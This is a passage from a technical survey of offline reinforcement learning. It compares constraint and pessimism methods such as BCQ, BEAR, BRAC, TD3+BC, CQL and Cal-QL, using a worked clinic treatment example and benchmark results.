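In the clinic, the factors for the horizon drop out. The estimate for Y is wrong by 0.5 and severe patients make up 17% of the log, so D is 0.085. With C at 4.7, the first term is 0.40, which is the overestimate for "B, then Y". Excluding Y reduces this term to zero without lowering the recovery rate, since Y is the worse treatment. But a minimum probability, such as BCQ's threshold, would also exclude A if the physicians had rarely given it. The recovery rate would then be 0.54 instead of 0.68, so L would be 0.14.

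Kumar and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind, which bars any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold ε. A second theorem shows that C is then finite, but not that it is small. If γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach makes up 1% of the log, the theorem only limits C to about 9,400 times its value for the behaviour policy. Simple arithmetic gives a tighter limit, because a state that makes up 1% of the data cannot become more than 100 times as common.

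The paper illustrates the trade-off with a small gridworld. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right and only occasionally tries something else. Ordinary backups carry large errors from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones. Backups that follow the behaviour policy spread less error, but they give the values of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. Backups limited to the behaviour policy's support keep most of the error in the rarely visited squares and still allow a good route.

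### Matching probabilities or matching support

A distribution constraint keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy, while a support constraint only rules out actions that the behaviour policy takes very rarely. The difference is largest when the behaviour policy is close to uniform. Suppose it chooses equally among ten actions, and only one is right. The log contains plenty of evidence about all ten, but a policy that must stay close to uniform will still act almost at random.

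A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over the learned policy's actions, where π is the learned policy and π_b is the logged one. Suppose the logged policy takes the right action 10% of the time. A KL limit of 0.5 lets the learned policy take that action about half the time, and always taking it requires a limit of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A support constraint with a threshold of 5% lets the learned policy always take the right action, because it allows any action that the logged policy takes at least 5% of the time.

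When ten actions are equally likely, BCQ's ten samples include the best one 65% of the time. A robot with three joints and ten settings for each has 1,000 possible actions, and the chance falls to 1%. BCQ's small adjustments help only if a sample is already close to the best action. Levine and colleagues describe a similar failure on a line of states, where the behaviour policy strongly prefers to step left but the goal is to the right. Learning with a support constraint finds the best policy in this example, but learning with a distribution constraint does not.

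### How BEAR works

BEAR does not know the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it compares samples of actions. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are actions from the learned policy, y and y′ are actions from the behaviour policy, and the kernel k scores how similar two actions are. A log with continuous states rarely contains several actions for the same state, so BEAR draws y and y′ from a model fitted to the log. Training repeats four steps:

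1. For the next state of a logged transition, BEAR samples several actions from a slowly changing copy of the policy.
2. Several Q-functions rate each action. BEAR combines the lowest and highest ratings with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, as BCQ does, and uses the best combined rating in the target.
3. It updates the policy towards actions whose lowest rating is high, while trying to keep the average MMD over logged states at or below 0.05.
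4. It enforces this limit by dual gradient descent. A multiplier sets how heavily the MMD counts against the policy, and BEAR raises the multiplier when the MMD is above 0.05 and lowers it when the MMD is below.

With unlimited samples and a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so limiting it would constrain the learned policy's probabilities as well as its support. BEAR uses small samples to avoid this. In simulations with up to ten samples, Kumar and colleagues found that the MMD barely distinguished a bell curve from a uniform distribution over roughly the same range. In training, four samples worked slightly better than ten. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the evidence for MMD as a support constraint is largely empirical, and reports that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrower datasets.

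Kumar and colleagues compared BEAR with BCQ and with TD3, which does not restrict its actions, on logs of one million transitions from four simulated robots.

| Source of the log | BEAR | BCQ | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Better than the log's average return | Poor | Often good |
| Partly trained policy | Best, by a large margin | Often close to behaviour cloning | Much worse than BEAR |
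| Near-optimal policy | Matches the log's return | Good | Fails |

TD3's success on random data supports the diagnosis, because a random policy tries every action and leaves none outside the data's support. With a KL constraint in place of the MMD, the values often diverged on data from partly trained policies, and even a carefully tuned KL constraint did worse than the MMD. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

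### BRAC finds little difference between the penalties

Later in 2019, *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) cast doubt on the explanation for BEAR's success. It introduced a common framework, behavior regularized actor-critic (BRAC), and varied one design choice at a time. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with its recommended limit, the multiplier on the constraint kept rising, which implied that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. In effect, BEAR was applying a large penalty, and a penalty with a fixed weight worked slightly better.

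BRAC can apply a penalty in two ways. Policy regularization subtracts it only when updating the policy. A value penalty also subtracts it from the estimated value of the next state in each target, so the estimated values of earlier actions reflect later departures from the log. The table below gives average returns over five logs per robot, calculated from Wu and colleagues' results.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
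|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy, without added noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| BCQ | 1,781 | 5,559 | 1,603 | 1,959 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| MMD, policy only | 2,412 | 6,168 | 1,902 | 2,857 |
| KL, policy only | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| MMD, value penalty | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
| KL, value penalty | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |

BEAR's average for Hopper includes a zero for one log on which its values diverged. None of the four penalties that Wu and colleagues tested was consistently best, and two measures designed to match support brought no clear benefit. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength for each variant, and they warn that applying the MMD's best settings to KL would wrongly make KL look worse.

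In the clinic example, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight w gives each treatment a probability proportional to π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/w).

| Rule | Patients given B | Severe patients given Y | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own mixture | 10% | 3% | 0.665 |
| KL on the policy only, w = 0.05 | 25% | 92% | 0.595 |
| KL as a value penalty, w = 0.05 | 4% | 92% | 0.651 |
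| KL as a value penalty, w = 0.2 | 6% | 12% | 0.669 |
| Treatments with at least 5% probability | 0% | 0% | 0.680 |
| Treatments with at least 1% probability | 100% | 100% | 0.380 |

With w = 0.05, both KL versions give Y to most of the severe patients. But the value penalty lowers the estimated value of the severe state from 0.78 to 0.63, so the learner largely avoids B. A support constraint gives the best result or the worst, depending on whether its threshold excludes Y.

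Wu and colleagues suspect that noise in their behaviour policies varied the states more than the actions taken in any one state, which would give support matching little advantage. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that distribution constraints fail when behaviour varies much more in some states than in others. In their maze, the logged policies agree in narrow corridors, where a wrong move hits a wall, but move almost at random in wide rooms. A strong constraint leaves the learner wandering in the rooms, while a weak one lets it hit the walls. With an approximate support constraint, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. Singh and colleagues found that the standard logs in D4RL, a benchmark from 2020, lack this unevenness, which may explain why distribution constraints do well there. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement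 Learning* (2025) still describes existing policy constraints as excessively conservative.

### TD3+BC adds one term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they needed to change to make an online method work offline. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a behaviour cloning term to TD3's policy update and rescales each feature of the state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy maximizes the average over logged states and actions of

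λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with λ = 2.5 / average |Q|

The method uses this objective for policy extraction, the step that turns a Q-function into a policy. The first term favours actions with high Q-values, and the second pulls the policy towards the logged action a. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between the terms similar across tasks with different reward scales. If the average is 250, λ is 0.01. If the Q-value then rises by 20 per unit of movement in one joint, the objective is highest when that joint's action is λ · 20/2 = 0.1 away from the logged one.

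The squared distance can favor a bad action when the log contains several good actions for similar states. If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, driving straight at it minimizes the average squared distance.

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 D4RL logs from three simulated robots. *D4RL* (2020) had already reported that constraining the policy to the data worked well on narrow and biased logs. D4RL scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

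| Method | Total score, 15 logs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| BRAC, policy only | 284.1 | not measured |
| Behaviour cloning | 595.3 | not measured |
| CQL | 764.3 | 4 h 11 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 974.6 | 2 h 12 min |
| TD3+BC | 979.3 | 39 min |

Fisher-BRC also keeps the policy near the data, while CQL lowers the estimated values of untried actions. Fujimoto and Gu reran both methods but took BRAC's scores from earlier reports.

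TD3+BC did poorly in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. It scored over 70 in the smallest maze, but at most 10.6 in the medium one and 0.2 in the large one. Fujimoto and Gu also found that all the offline methods they examined produced unstable policies. A policy with a good average score could fail badly in some episodes, and results varied between nearby stopping points in training. They suspect that state shift causes this instability, because the policy never acts in the environment during training. TD3+BC's cloning term constrains actions only in logged states.

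### What later benchmarks found

Much of TD3+BC's weakness in AntMaze came from details of its implementation. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added deeper networks, a value penalty and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. They also raised the discount factor γ to 0.999 for AntMaze. Their method, ReBRAC, averaged 76.8 there, compared with 28.7 for TD3+BC after similar tuning. When they removed one component at a time, ReBRAC's overall average fell from 72.2 to 11.4 without the policy penalty and to 38.0 without layer normalization. Without the value penalty it was 71.5, so the advantage Wu and colleagues had found for value penalties largely disappeared in this setting.

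*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods on 26 tasks from two benchmarks. Methods that constrain the policy carried over better from one benchmark to the other than methods that constrain the values. The value-constraining methods generally did worse on logs from programs that were still learning, and unconstrained methods often failed on logs from a mixture of policies. Implementation choices alone raised the total score of one method, CRR, by 34%.

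The strength of the imitation term also matters. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces TD3+BC's fixed balance with separate weights, learned during training, for the policy's different roles. The average score on AntMaze rose from 31.7 to 70.0.

*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, August 2026) reports an average score of 74.8 on 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method and 31.0 for the original ReBRAC. The new version drops the value penalty and uses a policy network that can represent several distinct good actions in the same state. It imitates the logged data in two ways, by raising the probability of logged actions and by pulling sampled actions towards them. Without the second kind of imitation, the average on six development tasks fell from 63.7 to 18.7, even after the researchers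 retuned the remaining weight. ReBRAC-v2 scored only 8.3 on a task with two cubes, where another method reached 40.1, and Tarasov and Katzschmann have no conclusive explanation for this.

ReBRAC-v2's design was chosen by trying about 600 configurations on six tasks, and two imitation weights were then tuned for each environment. On the 40 tasks used in neither step, ReBRAC-v2 still led by 74.1 to 54.2. But both steps used returns measured in the simulator, which a hospital with only past records could not obtain. Estimated values are a poor substitute for those returns. In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested whether a policy's average Q-value could identify the best settings and found that it was not a good indicator of performance, even when training had not diverged.

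## CQL lowers the value of untried actions, 2020

BCQ, BEAR and BRAC all limit the actions that the learned policy may take. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues changed the Q-function instead. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), trains the Q-function to give low values to actions that look attractive but are rare or absent in the log, so a policy that follows the Q-function is unlikely to choose them. This is a form of pessimism, the deliberate lowering of value estimates where data are sparse. CQL also needs no separate model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to fit when a log comes from many people or programs.

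### The terms of the objective

Ordinary training minimizes the Bellman error, which is the average squared distance between Q(s, a) and its target over the logged transitions. This gives the learner no direct information about actions missing from the log, so a neural network may assign them any value. CQL minimizes the Bellman error plus a penalty:

½ · average of [Q(s, a) − target]² + α · [average Q(s, a) for a from μ − average Q(s, a) for a from the log]

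The first part of the penalty lowers the values of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ, and the second raises the values of the logged actions. The weight α sets the strength of both parts. All the averages are over logged states.

Overestimates do harm when the policy acts on them, so μ should resemble the policy. Kumar and colleagues could have trained the Q-function fully for one policy, improved the policy and started again, but this would have been slow. They instead let μ be whichever distribution makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution is the softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The push-down part then becomes

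log Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions. This "log-sum-exp" is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions worth 5 and 1 it equals 5.02, and nearly all of the downward push falls on the better one.

With continuous actions the sum has infinitely many terms, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it from ten random actions and ten from the current policy, weighting each by the inverse of its probability. These weights become noisy for a robot hand with 24 joints, so a second version of CQL replaces the log-sum-exp with an average over the previous policy's actions, weighted towards those with high Q-values.

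### The solution for a single state

If the learner stores a separate value for each state and action, the minimum has an exact formula. Let β(a) be the share of logged decisions in a state that chose action a. A small increase in Q(a) changes the Bellman error at the rate β(a) · [Q(a) − target(a)], the push-down term at the rate αμ(a), and the push-up term at the rate −αβ(a). At the minimum these add up to zero. Dividing by β(a) gives

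Q(a) = target(a) − α · [μ(a)/β(a) − 1], with μ(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(a′)

CQL lowers an action's value when its softmax probability exceeds its share of the logged actions in that state, and raises the value when the probability is below that share. The average value of the logged actions in the state stays the same.

In the clinic's log, X has a recovery rate of 0.5. Y has a logged rate of 0.8, but its true rate is 0.3, and only 5 of the 170 severe patients received it. Since μ depends on the Q-values, the learner must solve for both together. At α = 0.01, the softmax gives Y a probability of 0.53, which is 18 times its share of the log. The penalty is 0.01 × (18 − 1) = 0.17, which lowers the value of Y from 0.80 to 0.63.

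| α | X | Y | A | B | Learned plan | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | B, then Y | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.61 | A, then Y | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.48 | A, then X | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −1.62 | 0.81 | −0.51 | A, then X | 0.68 |

At α = 0.01 the learner still prefers Y to X, but it returns to A at stage 1 because it now values the severe state at less than the stable state's 0.7. The penalty also lowers the value of B, which only 10% of patients received. CQL therefore removes most of the damage at this α without correcting the preference for Y that caused it.

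The estimate for X overtakes the estimate for Y when α reaches 0.018. At α = 0.02 the estimate for Y is still 0.18 too high, but the learner chooses correctly because it ranks X above Y. At α = 1 the ranking is the same, but the values no longer make sense as recovery rates.

The useful size of α depends on the scale of the rewards. If each recovery counted as 100 instead of 1, X would overtake Y at α = 1.8. The formula also uses the share of patients who received a treatment, not their number. If the log were a hundred times larger and 400 of 500 patients on Y had recovered, there would be good evidence that Y works, but the same α would lower its value by the same amount. Kumar and colleagues sketch a variant whose penalty shrinks as the number of observations grows.

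### What the theorems guarantee

The simplest theorem covers CQL without the push-up term. If α is large enough to outweigh the error from limited data, every Q-value at a logged state is a lower bound on the action's true value under the policy being evaluated. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The theorem also requires that the distribution μ include only actions that the log contains. In the severe state, if μ splits evenly between X and Y, the penalty lowers Y's Q-value by 17α and X's by about 0.5α, so an α of about 0.03 is enough to bring Y's down to its true value.

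To judge a policy, the learner needs to bound only the average value of the actions that the policy takes. With the push-up term, CQL gives a tighter lower bound on this average, provided that μ equals the policy and α is again large enough, but it can overestimate individual actions. For a policy that gives Y to every severe patient, α = 0.016 puts Y at 0.27, just below its true value, and X at 0.516, slightly above its true value. Kumar and colleagues also prove that pushing up values under any distribution other than the logged one would break the guarantee for some policy.

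In a single state, the penalty lowers the policy's value by

α · Σ π(a) · [π(a)/β(a) − 1]

where π is the policy. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify the sum as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 33 for always giving Y, 0.03 for always giving X, and zero for the physicians' own mixture. The zero limits the guarantee. Because the patients on Y were lucky, the log puts the mixture's recovery rate among severe patients at 0.509 instead of 0.494, and no value of α removes that error. In longer tasks the reductions add up over the decisions. With γ = 0.99, a policy with the same divergence in every state loses 100 times the single-state amount.

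These bounds apply to a fixed policy, but CQL changes its policy throughout training. The bound on the policy's value still holds if the policy stays close enough to the softmax of the current Q-values, so Kumar and colleagues updated the policy with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-function's. They extended the bound to linear functions, and to neural networks by approximating the network as linear during each small update, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

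Another theorem shows that, with a large enough α, CQL makes the gap between the average value of logged actions and the average value of actions drawn from μ larger than it would be under the true values. In the clinic, X is better than Y by 0.2, but at α = 1 CQL estimates the difference as 2.19. When the gap is wide, a network that somewhat misjudges an untried action will still rank it below the logged ones.

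Kumar and colleagues used logged data from Hopper to compare the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions with the Q-value of the logged action. Under BEAR, which constrains the policy but not the Q-function, the highest Q-value among the random actions was larger. On expert data, the difference kept growing and the policy eventually deteriorated. Under CQL, the logged action's Q-value generally remained higher.

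The last two theorems link CQL to methods that constrain the policy. The policy that looks best under CQL's values maximizes its return in the world defined by the log, minus α times its divergence from the behaviour policy in the states it would visit there. In the clinic, the penalty is 35α for "B, then Y" and 0.11α for "A, then X". The penalty for the plan with B is so large partly because the plan would bring 80% of patients to the decision where it departs furthest from the log. BRAC's value penalty works in a similar way.

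It follows that, with high probability, the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, minus an error term. The error term grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state. It is also reduced by CQL's gain over the behaviour policy in the environment estimated from the log. Because this guarantee is relative to the physicians' 0.665, it does not ensure a plan close to the best one.

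### The D4RL benchmark

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on *D4RL*, a collection of tasks and logs that Justin Fu and colleagues released in April 2020. Most earlier tests had used logs from partly trained policies, where simple methods did well. D4RL added logs from human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and mixtures of policies.

| Group of tasks | Where the logs come from | Main difficulty |
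|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | Random, partly trained and expert policies, alone or mixed | Poor or narrow data |
| Maze2D, AntMaze | A planner travelling between various places in a maze | Joining parts of different routes |
| Adroit, a simulated hand | 25 human demonstrations per task, copies of them, or an expert program | Little data, many joints |
| FrankaKitchen | People operating a robot arm | Combining subtasks |
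| Flow, CARLA | Simulated drivers | Realistic traffic, camera images |

The score is 100 × (return − random return)/(expert return − random return), so a policy can score below 0 or above 100. AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, and its score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

Fu and colleagues also tried to stop researchers from tuning their methods in the simulator, which would not be possible in a real offline problem. They set aside some tasks for tuning and others for final scores. On the robot tasks, for example, researchers could tune on HalfCheetah but had to use the same settings on Hopper. The benchmark also does not explore the kind of randomness in the environment found in healthcare, as its designers note. The clinic's mistake about Y depends entirely on such randomness.

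### Scores in 2020

The CQL paper compared its method with behaviour cloning, BEAR, two versions of BRAC, and SAC, which has no protection against untried actions. Each score below is the average of four training runs.

| Log | Best of the earlier methods | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| walker2d-random-expert | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| hopper-random-expert | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 53.0 | 92.5 |
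| walker2d-medium | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 108.2 | 104.8 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| kitchen-partial | 33.8 | 49.8 |

CQL's advantage was largest on logs that mix good and bad policies. A policy that must stay close to such a mixture has to imitate some of the bad behaviour. On logs from a single policy, CQL did about as well as the best earlier method, and on walker2d-medium it scored slightly below BRAC with a value penalty. CQL was the only method in the comparison that ever succeeded in the large mazes, but it failed in about 85% of attempts.

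The results in *D4RL* cover more methods and tasks and are less favourable to CQL. BCQ, which the CQL paper left out, scored 6.7 on antmaze-large-play. On pen-human, where the program learns to twirl a pen from human demonstrations, BCQ scored 68.9 and the two versions of CQL scored 37.5 and 55.8. In the smallest Maze2D task, which uses a moving point instead of a four-legged robot, CQL scored 5.7 and unprotected SAC scored 88.2.

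One of the large margins in the CQL paper looks like a copying error. The paper reports 98.7 for CQL on walker2d-medium-expert and at most 11.3 for any other method, but the other five scores are identical to those it reports for a different Walker2d dataset. In *D4RL*, CQL has a much smaller lead on walker2d-medium-expert, scoring 111.0 against 81.6 for BRAC with a value penalty.

Removing the push-up term lowered CQL's average return on hopper-medium from 1,866 to 1,028 but hardly changed it on hopper-medium-expert.

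### Atari with 1% of the data

For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues added the penalty to QR-DQN. They used the logs from which QR-DQN and REM had earlier learned well without any constraint, but kept only a small sample of each log.

| Game | QR-DQN, 1% of the log | REM, 1% | CQL, 1% | Best of QR-DQN and REM, 10% | CQL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −13.8 | −6.9 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
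| Breakout | 7.9 | 11.0 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
| Q*bert | 384 | 343 | 14,012 | 8,624 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 500 | 779 | 3,937 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 166 | 387 | 592 | 189 | 156 |

CQL led in all five games with 1% of the data and in three of the five with 10%. This supports the view that the earlier methods had succeeded because their logs were large and varied. Kumar and colleagues used α = 4 with 1% of the data and α = 1 with 10%, in line with the theory that less pessimism is needed with more data. The Asterix scores are odd, however, because every method either did better with less data or gained very little from more.

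### Checking the lower bound

The researchers also compared the value each method predicted for its own policy with the return the policy obtained. If the prediction is a lower bound, the predicted value minus the return should be negative.

| Method | hopper-medium-expert | hopper-mixed | hopper-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the push-up term | −151 | −23 | −157 |
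| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest of 20 Q-functions | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

CQL's predictions were too low on all three logs, and the push-up term brought them closer to the true values, as the theory predicts. Taking the lowest of 20 separately trained Q-functions did not prevent enormous overestimates. The test covers only one robot. Because it averages predictions over logged states, it does not show whether the values are also too low in the new states a policy reaches in use.

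### Too much pessimism

Critics soon argued that CQL lowers values more than necessary. Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert data from Walker2d and HalfCheetah into datasets of a million transitions each. CQL's scores fell as they raised the random share from 50% to 90%. They attribute the fall to imbalance, because a few good examples have little effect when most are poor. But the number of expert transitions also fell, from 500,000 to 100,000, so part of the decline may come from having less expert data.

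Their remedy groups similar transitions and samples more often from the small groups. It also strengthens the push-up term in each state by a capped amount that depends on the χ² divergence. In a learner with separate values for each state, this adds the same amount to the value of every action in that state. It therefore cannot directly change the choice between X and Y, but it raises the severe state's value in the comparison between A and B.

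Using a single α for all transitions causes a related problem. A high α strengthens the penalty and keeps the policy close to the logged data, which helps only if that data is good. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ACL-QL*, trained CQL on HalfCheetah with α set to 1, 10 and 20, and the highest setting did better on expert data and worse on random data.

The useful range of α can be narrow. Suppose the clinic's physicians had given B to 900 patients and A to 100, while the proportions and results among severe patients stayed the same. CQL would still need α above 0.018 to reject Y, which has five misleading results at stage 2. But with α above about 0.029, CQL would also reject A, now the rare treatment, despite its hundred accurate results at stage 1, just as BCQ's threshold did.

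*ACL-QL* replaces α with two learned weights, one for the push-down term and one for the push-up term. The weights vary with the state and action so that good transitions get a stronger upward push than bad ones. Training also encourages the Q-values to stay between those of ordinary Q-learning and CQL. Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, but the method must first score the quality of each logged transition.

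### Choosing α without trying the policy

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) put CQL through an early independent test. In a small gridworld, CQL achieved the highest returns of the methods compared on expert, medium and random data, but only after careful tuning for each log. Another log mixed routes of different quality to the same goal:

| α | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500, a failure |
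| 0.01 | 13, the best route |
| 0.1 or 1 | 17, a worse route |

The researchers could not reproduce CQL's published performance on continuous control. They found that the official code contained an extra term in the penalty and other details missing from the paper. Their results stayed poor even after they included these details, which they attributed to the method's sensitivity to how its settings are balanced.

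Kumar and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. In their main robot experiments, they adjusted α during training. The user sets a threshold τ, and α rises when the difference between the push-down and push-up averages is above τ and falls when it is below. On antmaze-medium-diverse, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with a fixed α of 5. In 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents this automatic adjustment as one of two common options, alongside a fixed α, often between 1 and 10.

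But the user must also choose τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to about minus one million. On human demonstrations, values diverged above a million in some cases with τ = 10, while τ = 5 worked. Kumar and colleagues picked these settings by looking at the predicted Q-values, without running the policies, so an offline user could do the same. This check can detect plainly impossible values, but it would not help the clinic choose between α = 0.01 and α = 0.02, since both give plausible recovery rates and only one leads to X.

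*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces CQL's sensitivity to the penalty weight α. It keeps CQL's penalty but computes targets from the rewards of several consecutive logged steps, so the targets depend less on estimates for untried actions. On Walker2d tasks, the method kept its high scores at small values of α, while CQL did not.

### Losing a good policy when new data arrive

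Many users want to train a policy offline and then fine-tune it with a limited amount of new experience. Policies trained with CQL often got worse at the start of fine-tuning. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced the problem to the scale of CQL's Q-values. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object, the Q-values were far below the true returns after offline training. When fine-tuning began, the values jumped and the success rate dropped. The success rate recovered only as the values reached the true range.

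Suppose a clinic's network estimates the value of treatment X at 0.2 and treatment Y at 0.1, when their true values are 0.5 and 0.3. The ranking is correct, so the underestimates do no harm offline. The clinic then tries Y on some new patients, and the estimate for Y rises to 0.3. Y now looks better than X, so the learner switches to the worse treatment until new results for X correct its estimate too.

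Cal-QL prevents this by keeping the policy's estimated value at or above the true value of a reference policy, normally the behaviour policy. Nakamoto and colleagues call such estimates calibrated. They change one line of CQL, replacing Q(s, a) in the push-down term with the larger of Q(s, a) and the reference value, so the penalty stops lowering an estimate once it falls below the reference value. The reference value can be calculated from the total rewards in the log, without bootstrapping. For severe patients the reference value would be 0.51, and a treatment that turned out to be worth 0.3 could no longer look better than X.

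The researchers tested the change on 11 tasks from mazes, kitchens, a robot hand and a robot arm.

| Method | Average score before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

On the pen task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 during fine-tuning, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Removing the penalty when new data arrive made performance worse on average. The average starting scores of CQL and Cal-QL are almost equal, so calibration improves fine-tuning far more than it improves the offline policy. Calibration helps mainly when the log is narrow. On a varied maze log, CQL's values were already above the reference, and the two methods performed alike.

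### CQL in later research

CQL is no longer the leading method on D4RL. The simpler TD3+BC had overtaken it on the robot logs by 2021. The benchmark has also become less informative. *D5RL* (2024) reports that scores on the most widely used offline datasets are approaching their ceiling and may not reflect realistic tasks, and it proposes new datasets based on models of real robots.

Researchers in 2026 mostly use CQL as a component or a point of comparison. *ANCHOR* (2026), an offline-to-online training method, builds on CQL's objective. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses CQL as a baseline on data from tutoring software because of its reputation for limiting overestimation. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports better results than CQL on D4RL's robot and maze tasks by adding an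 uncertainty estimate and occasional questions about which of two actions is better. In its algorithm, an oracle that knows the optimal Q-function answers those questions. A hospital would have to ask its physicians instead, and they might never have seen the treatment.

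## What fixed data can guarantee, 2020 to 2022

CQL's penalty depends on the share of patients who received a treatment. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, instead based the penalty on the uncertainty of each estimate, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. They proved that the log then needs to cover only the policy used for comparison, such as the best one, not every policy the learner might choose. Other researchers found that in large problems, even a log with good coverage and a correct set of candidate Q-functions may be far too small to learn from.

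### Pessimistic value iteration

The method of Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last decision:

1. For every state and action, estimate from the log the reward plus the value of the next state. After the last decision, that value is zero.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a). The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its own penalty.
3. If the result is negative or exceeds the largest reward still obtainable, move it to the nearer limit.
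4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when estimating the previous decision.

Many online learners add a similar term to encourage exploration. Jin and colleagues reverse its sign.

In the clinic example, Hoeffding's inequality can supply the penalty. For n outcomes between 0 and 1, there is at most a 5% chance that the true average is more than √(ln 20 / (2n)) below the observed average.

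| Decision | Patients | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, the only treatment | 830 | 0.700 | 0.042 | 0.658 |
| Severe, X | 165 | 0.500 | 0.095 | 0.405 |
| Severe, Y | 5 | 0.800 | 0.547 | 0.253 |
| Stage 1, A | 900 | 0.632 | 0.041 | 0.591 |
| Stage 1, B | 100 | 0.455 | 0.122 | 0.333 |

The learner chooses the best plan, which is X over Y and then A over B. It values this plan at 0.59 instead of the correct 0.68, but the error does not change its choice.

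The number of patients matters here in a way it did not for CQL or BCQ. If 400 of 500 patients on Y had recovered, Y would have a pessimistic value of 0.75, and the learner would choose it. Suppose instead that the physicians had given B to 900 patients and A to 100, with still only five on Y. BCQ's threshold removed A in that case, but pessimistic value iteration chooses A, by 0.49 to 0.45, because 100 patients are enough evidence.

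The protection would have failed if all five patients on Y had recovered, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Y's pessimistic value would then be 0.453, higher than X's. A would still be the first choice, so the recovery rate would be 0.66.

### Why one policy's coverage is enough

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a short proof for a single decision. Suppose every lower bound is valid. The learner picks the treatment with the highest lower bound, so that bound is at least as high as the best treatment's. The chosen treatment is worth at least its lower bound, so the loss is at most the gap between the best treatment's true value and its own lower bound. For severe patients, this gap is 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, however little the log contains about Y.

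For several decisions, Jin and colleagues split the loss into three parts. The figures on the right are for ordinary Q-learning in the clinic.

| Part of the loss | Q-learning |
|---|---|
| Overestimation along the learned policy's path | 0.40 |
| Underestimation along the best policy's path | 0 |
| Estimated advantage of the best policy's actions over the learned policy's | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.30 |

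They call the 0.40 a spurious correlation. It is the optimizer's curse again, because the learner uses the same log to estimate values and to choose the policy. Valid penalties make this part zero or negative, and the greedy choice does the same for the last part. What remains is

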